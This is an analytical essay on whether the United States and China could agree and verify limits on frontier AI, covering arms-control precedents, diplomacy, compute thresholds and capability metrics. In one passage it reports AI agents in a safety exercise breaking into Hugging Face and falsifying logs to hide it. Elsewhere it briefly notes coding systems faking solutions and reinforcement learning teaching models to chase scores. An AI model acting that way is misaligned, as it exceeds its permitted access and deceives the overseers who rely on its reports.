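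Enemies could try to get around defences by changing how they deliver their weapons, using decoys, missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably or bombs smuggled in with illegal drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, and Fearon attributes its development partly to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Fearon also expects AI's effects on conventional war to arrive slowly. Even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Better targeting would probably help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground. The argument that AI's effects will arrive slowly is weaker for cyber weapons, which need no factories. Fearon accepts that a country able to disable its enemy's military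 networks while protecting its own could gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons can substitute for AI in preventing invasion, but not in all of AI's other uses. He thinks AI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States could threaten to use nuclear weapons in response, but such a threat is less believable over Taiwan than over an American city. A government might therefore consider AI unnecessary for its survival but essential for winning the war it is most likely to fight.

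Nuclear deterrence could nevertheless help an AI agreement in some of the ways hydrogen bombs helped the germ-weapons ban. A government that trusted its deterrent could tolerate some undetected cheating, because the cheater still could not conquer it. But the same confidence would make the rival's AI less frightening, giving the government less reason to seek a limit.

Governments may also not share Fearon's confidence. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Such a state would consider AI essential even if neutralising its weapons was technically impossible.

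### If the owner cannot control it

A weapon is worth less to an owner who cannot control it. One objection to germ weapons in 1969 was that nobody could be sure how far an attack would spread. Brundage writes that developers know how to build ever smarter AI systems but do not yet know how to understand or control them reliably. For example, coding systems sometimes produce something that only looks like a solution.

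In the earlier example of an arms race, a leader sure of winning expected to gain 2 from racing and nothing from a mutual cap, so it preferred to race. If the race could instead end in a system that nobody can control, leaving each country 50 worse off, the leader does better under the cap once the chance of that outcome exceeds about 4 per cent. At 10 per cent, it expects to lose 3.2 by racing.

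The leader would still do worse by stopping alone. If the rival carried on and the danger stayed at 10 per cent, the leader would expect to lose 9.5. Even if the rival then slowed down and removed the danger, the leader would lose 5 by coming second. A government can therefore accept a mutual limit because of a shared danger and still be unwilling to stop first.

AI differs from germ weapons in ways that make restraint harder. Governments saw too little military value in germ weapons to justify the risk, while AI is useful long before it becomes dangerous. Governments may also expect engineers to work out how to control AI, and one that expected its own engineers to do so first would have another reason to keep racing.

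People who agree that AI is dangerous can also disagree about the remedy. Brundage blames speed and wants common safety standards that outsiders can check. He notes that in 2025 the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Kreps thinks the danger is greatest when nobody knows how far rivals have advanced, so she favours fast development that rivals can observe. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stayed secret.

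Fearon worries most about terrorists and small groups using AI to make biological weapons. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this, although AI's civilian uses would make that very difficult. Such cooperation would be non-proliferation rather than a limit on the two powers themselves.

### What each government seems to believe

American and Chinese leaders have described AI as both a prize and a danger. Lonergan quotes President Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan's call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In November 2026 Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

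Lonergan also cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, undermine trust between countries and escalate conflicts. A public paper is weaker evidence than an internal assessment, because governments write such papers partly to influence other countries.

China is behind in the most capable models, so the limits its warnings support would also help it catch up. Lonergan adds that China worries that AI threatens the Communist Party as well as international security. Chinese and American officials who call for "human control" may therefore mean different things.

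Recent accidents have given both governments practical reasons for concern. VOA also reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Lonergan writes that false intelligence written by AI almost led to war between Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026, during an American military operation against Iran.

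Historians can now read the once-secret options paper behind Nixon's decision on germ weapons, but they may have to wait decades for similar papers on AI. Until then, the best evidence that a government fears losing control of AI is action it would otherwise avoid, such as delaying a useful military system because testers could not control it, ordering its own companies to slow down, or telling its rival about an embarrassing accident.

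So far, both governments' visible actions mostly show how much they value AI. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

The United States lets Nvidia sell China some advanced chips, including its H200 processors, under licence, which is harder to interpret. The US government may doubt that Chinese progress in AI would seriously endanger the country, or it may expect the chips to make little difference or value something else it gains from the sales.

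### Dialogue without limits

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have since agreed to discuss AI more broadly, but few promises of restraint are on record.

| Date | What the two sides reportedly agreed | Record | What it would restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official statement | One use of AI |
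| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents | American fact sheet; China's account mentions continued dialogue | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | The US treasury secretary's remarks to CNBC | Some uses of AI, depending on what "involved" means |

The 2024 statement probably required neither country to give up much, since few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. It also leaves AI a large role, because a president could make the final decision after AI had detected the attack, analysed the intelligence and recommended a response. Lonergan cites research in which some language models were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A rival could hardly check whether a state was keeping a promise like this one, as CNAS observed of AI in nuclear command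 generally.

The September 2026 agreement followed a White House meeting between Trump and Xi. In its fact sheet, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to the Chinese account, the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and AI must stay under human control.

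Lonergan calls these arrangements confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and reduce the risk of accidental war. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and nobody would verify or enforce them. Schelling and Halperin's broader definition of arms control would include the incident channel, just as it includes a telephone hotline. But a government can agree to a hotline without giving up any weapon, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that it would accept a cap.

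Confidence-building measures can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments added centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

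They are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

For the AI channel to work, governments must first learn about accidents at companies in their own countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree when to notify each other, for example when an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, so even a hotline can involve a mild form of the trade-off between transparency and security.

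Such domestic reporting rules would be better evidence of concern than the channel itself, because companies would have to disclose failures they might prefer to hide. The rules would still not limit what companies could build.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

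If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a person could be "involved" by approving each attack, by approving a list of a thousand targets or by switching on a weapon that then chose its own targets. Requiring approval for each attack would slow an army that wanted to act faster than its enemy, while requiring only that a person switch on the weapon would restrict very little. Without a written text, neither government can easily hold the other to the stricter meaning.

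During the same visit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. That position is compatible with an informal understanding with Xi, but much less so with a binding treaty that includes inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

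### Chip controls as a limit on China

The United States limits AI development in China through export controls on the most advanced chips. China never agreed to these controls, and they do not limit how much computing power American companies or armed forces can use. Chip makers lose some sales, but the United States gives up no military capability.

Chip controls are therefore not a precedent for a major power accepting a limit on its own AI. They lack even the consent that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had from the countries it restricted. The controls fit the view that powers prefer limits that favour them.

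They could still become part of a bargain. Brundage suggests making access to next-generation chips conditional on meeting agreed safety standards, and possibly switching chips off remotely after a confirmed violation. China would get chips it could not otherwise buy, but it would have reason to fear depending on hardware that a foreign government could disable. The arrangement would also remain one-sided unless American companies had to meet the same standards.

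If the controls keep China well behind, they could also make a mutual cap less likely, because the United States would have less reason to trade away its lead. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each country may expect to win and refuse a cap.

### How the major powers voted on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, are a narrower and older subject of diplomacy. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In September 2026 they agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

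That November they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a rulebook, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

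Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc also reports that, according to two European diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules. Members eventually agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and have experts report in 2028, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

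The major powers had already shown their positions in United Nations votes. The table draws on the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for 2023 and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025, and on Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* for 2026.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
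|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Did not oppose or abstain | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Against | Abstained |

These resolutions are not binding, so a vote in favour is weak evidence that a country would accept a treaty, but a vote against is stronger evidence that it is reluctant to accept one.

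The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats said the 2025 resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Because the two texts were similar, the change of administration is the most likely reason for the switch.

Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in opposing the resolution on nuclear command. The American vote did not necessarily contradict the 2024 statement with China, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding them.

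China's position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that the ambiguity is deliberate. China says it favours a binding treaty once conditions are ripe, but it risks little by saying so while the United States and Russia are blocking one.

Russia's opposition to limits does not fit the idea that a country behind in a technology will seek to restrict it. Russia trails the United States and China in frontier AI, but its army relies heavily on drones in Ukraine. A government may care more about how much its forces expect to use a weapon than about its rank in the underlying technology.

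Campaigners now suggest taking the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations without Russian or American consent. A treaty made this way might stigmatise autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the major powers if they stayed out, as they did with the mine ban.

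## Whether limits on AI could be monitored and would last

Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted to limit frontier AI, each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and the limit would have to stay effective despite rapid technical change. Most proposals start with compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations.

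### Declaring large training runs

Daley examines a deal under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute, and accept monitoring of it. The deal would set no caps, so both could go on building more capable models, but each would get earlier warning of what the other was doing.

Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records designed to reveal tampering. A secretariat governed by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories and ask to visit a site if the two did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host advanced chips would also have to cooperate, because a developer could otherwise train its models abroad.

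Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if each would lose more from being surprised than it would gain from secrecy. For example, if each expects to spend 4 units on an emergency build-up when its rival surprises it, and to gain 3 by hiding its own progress, exchanging warnings leaves each better off by 1. But if the leader also sees a 10 per cent chance that secrecy would bring it a monopoly worth 50, that adds 5 to the value of secrecy, raising it to 8, and joining the deal would leave the leader worse off by 4.

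Daley assumes, without arguing for it, that both governments want warning. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that the United States may not want it, though a slogan is weak evidence of what officials expect.

### How suspicion grows

A monitor checking a declared run might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the run is doing. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, hiring records and electricity use, these reports might show when the next model is due. The monitor could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government would have to guess what its rival might eventually learn.

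Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets and so increase the fear of spying. Better technology may not help, because AI that can find a hidden training run in a set of records can also find secrets in them.

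Technical analysis alone cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept, as the dispute over three or seven nuclear inspections showed. The two governments would have to decide how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real flaws and others to be attempts to block the agreement by demanding the impossible.

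Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Engineers would separate the answer about compliance from all other information, monitors would receive only that answer, and the inspected country could check what they collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic methods might let chips prove how they had been used without revealing training details. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would withstand a hostile state. Daley also wants experts to test ways of cheating before negotiators commit to positions, and expects these measures to slow the cycle without ending it.

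The cycle is a prediction, since no AI monitoring regime exists to test it. Inspections under the INF Treaty continued for 13 years even though Soviet officials complained about what the American X-ray scanner could reveal, which suggests that the cycle is not inevitable. However, AI changes much faster than missiles, so negotiators would more often have to revisit what monitors may see.

Monitors would also have to work fast. If they discover a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the rival has lost the chance to respond. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

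### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants to stop frontier AI development because it fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while researchers learned to control them.

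| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve, and only with techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would apply to models of a size companies were already training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

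The draft would also give countries 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. MIRI chose this size partly because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Companies could keep running existing models. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one.

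Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would initially form the council in charge, and each would have a veto. Inspectors could search suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only with the council's unanimous approval, so either power could block a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these searches, gives the accused state no such veto. The draft partly makes up for the veto by relying on each country's spies and satellites and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

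It would also allow fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. That would make the treaty easier to accept, but a rival would probably be most suspicious of these sites.

Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and could escalate to cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to treat such strikes as aggression. The threat might deter a small country, but a strike on the United States or China would risk nuclear war, and neither is likely to keep a promise not to retaliate.

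### How the draft answers the lack of precedent

MIRI attaches a note on historical precedents to almost every article. For numerical caps, it cites the battleship treaty and a 1974 agreement that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For continuous monitoring, it cites the nuclear inspectorate, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. For limits on research, it cites a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it.

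MIRI says these cases show that states can put such measures into practice, not that the measures would work for AI. Even that claim is generous when applied to the treaty as a whole, because the caps left the major powers with large fleets and arsenals, nuclear inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, and the American law kept research secret without stopping it. MIRI also acknowledges that its withdrawal rules go beyond any it readily found in earlier treaties, and that governments are not yet willing to sign.

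MIRI's stronger argument is that governments would accept the treaty if they understood that superintelligence built by anyone could kill their own people. A government that believed this would not consider superintelligence essential to its security, so the record of states refusing to give up weapons they needed would be less relevant. But the treaty would also stop improvements in less powerful AI, which armies and companies would still want.

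MIRI also describes a hypothetical, gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would first make joint promises and share some information. They would then notify each other of large training runs, much as in Daley's deal, and only later negotiate limits.

### Why a compute limit weakens over time

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

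C / g^t

MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. Sixteen H100 chips could then train it in 27 days instead of two years. To provide the same assurance, monitors would have to lower the size of the smallest cluster they track by two-thirds every year, until they were tracking ordinary home computers.

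A single discovery could also make a compute threshold obsolete with little warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 7, roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

For this reason the draft would ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 AI researchers, few enough to follow, but admits that a small group using ordinary computers could be hard to find. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because the compute limit depends on it and it is much harder to verify.

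Developers can also spread a training run across many sites. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but monitors would still have to find them. MIRI expects sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. If a hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s each could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. In practice, slow connections between sites would make the run take longer, but better methods could reduce the delay.

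A third problem is that developers can make some existing models more capable without another training run, by using more computation on each question. When MIRI wrote the draft, it thought existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research by themselves. It warned that once models could, a treaty would have to control how people used them as well as how they trained them, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

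That point may already have arrived. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. A treaty signed now might therefore have to provide for monitoring the ordinary use of data centres, where companies and governments keep many of their other secrets.

### Measuring capability instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more direct measure of progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage of N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its log-perplexity is

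L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

OpenAI tests how well its models predict samples of the company's own code that it keeps out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent. A model that began solving long-standing problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, a probability of about 47 per cent.

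Under a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, developers would promise not to pass an agreed score until they could monitor AI better. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define exactly what they would have to achieve or name who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability and adjust the limits over time. They said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories were following similar standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

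A score has one clear advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects some gains in efficiency. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. But thezvi also points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models became much more capable.

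On 4 December Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and argued that the measure is not enough because it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining score. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

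| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score used by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores in ways its developers did not intend. He suggested combining safeguards, including tests of finished models, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and external auditors who work inside the companies.

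According to Kaplan's figures, most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, so a compute cap at that level would not have stopped them.

Rival governments need a measure that is harder to manipulate than one used by companies with similar aims. A country cheating on a cap would want its model to look weak, and it could easily submit an older model or deliberately spoil the model's predictions. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to the real model, which may be the country's most valuable secret. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify even the figures OpenAI has published.

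A country can also exploit a poor measure without cheating, as the superpowers did when they added warheads to each missile under SALT I. Compute limits have the same weakness, but chips and power lines at least provide evidence that a developer cannot easily fake. Capability tests may therefore be more useful for showing when a compute limit is out of date than for replacing it, and MIRI's draft uses them this way.

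### What happens when a deal ends

Pachocki's plan would let developers exceed a limit once they had met a safety goal. Finke calls such a test a "relaxation condition" and compares several without building a formal model. None of the treaties in Finke's survey includes conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

According to Finke, a good condition would accurately show whether AI had become safe enough, leave governments free to decide for themselves, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks them in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would probably put their own freedom first.

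These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but its arrival doesn't show whether AI is safe. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to judge. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

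Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to expire may spend its last years preparing to race. If one country has four times as many chips as its rival when the agreement ends, and both then start the same large training run, the rival will need twelve months to finish what takes the first country three. That nine-month gap would be larger than the seven-month lead Finke says the United States has now. A government that foresaw this might refuse to sign unless the agreement also limited stocks of chips.

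Finke does not analyse the relative positions of the United States and China when the deal ended. The recommended four-month notice period for withdrawal is meant to let members stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that is catching up. A short notice period helps a member respond to such a threat, but it also gives the other members less time to react if that member is planning to break out. The missile-defence treaty could work with six months' notice because a nationwide defence would take years to build, whereas a country with enough chips could start a forbidden training run at once.

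MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by requiring 12 months' notice and making the departing country give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A major power that wanted to leave to build better AI would have little reason to comply. MIRI mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's data centres. These would make breakout harder, but each government would have to trust its main rival not to use the switch in a crisis.

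### Warning, caps and non-proliferation compared

| | Mutual warning | Cap on the leading powers | Keeping advanced AI from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States and China give up | Secrecy about large training runs | More capable models | Some exports and the freedom to release advanced models |
| Closest precedents | Notice of new battleships under the 1922 treaty; Cold War hotlines | Limits on battleships and missiles; the failed atomic plan of 1946 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
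| How the precedents fared | States often accepted them but could easily abandon them | Some lasted for years, but the attempt to stop development of the bomb failed | The treaty has lasted since 1970, although four countries outside it have the bomb |
| Main problem for AI | The leader may hope for a monopoly | Both powers may consider the technology essential | People can copy models easily |

Some historical precedents support mutual warning, but most were much less intrusive than Daley's deal. A hotline requires no access to laboratories, and a battleship under construction was hard to hide. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests easier first steps, including an emergency line, regular talks and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat". Chinese state television had called for distinguishing such threats from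 ordinary technological competition. A narrow definition would help officials decide when to warn each other, but these steps would not reveal a secret training run.

Limits on how many weapons a country has, such as warhead limits, have a more encouraging record than limits on how good those weapons can be. MIRI's cap is of the second, harder kind because it would stop both countries from improving a technology they were still learning to use. A cap set above the largest current training runs would constrain them less at first, rather like the 1972 ban on missile defences that nobody could yet build, but it would also allow more dangerous models before training runs reached it. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China would not pause. His objection applies to a unilateral pause but not to a mutual cap that each side could verify.

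Non-proliferation has the strongest record, mainly because it requires less of the countries that are ahead. Bessent's agenda for talks with China reportedly included ways to keep powerful models from non-state groups. Controlling chips would not be enough, because Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, and no government can recall every copy of a released model. The Center for American Progress describes this openness as central to China's AI strategy, so a non-proliferation agreement would require China to change its commercial strategy. The agreement would still not protect either power from dangerous systems built in the other's laboratories.

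The three designs can overlap. MIRI thinks another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped, so its draft would also deny advanced chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join.
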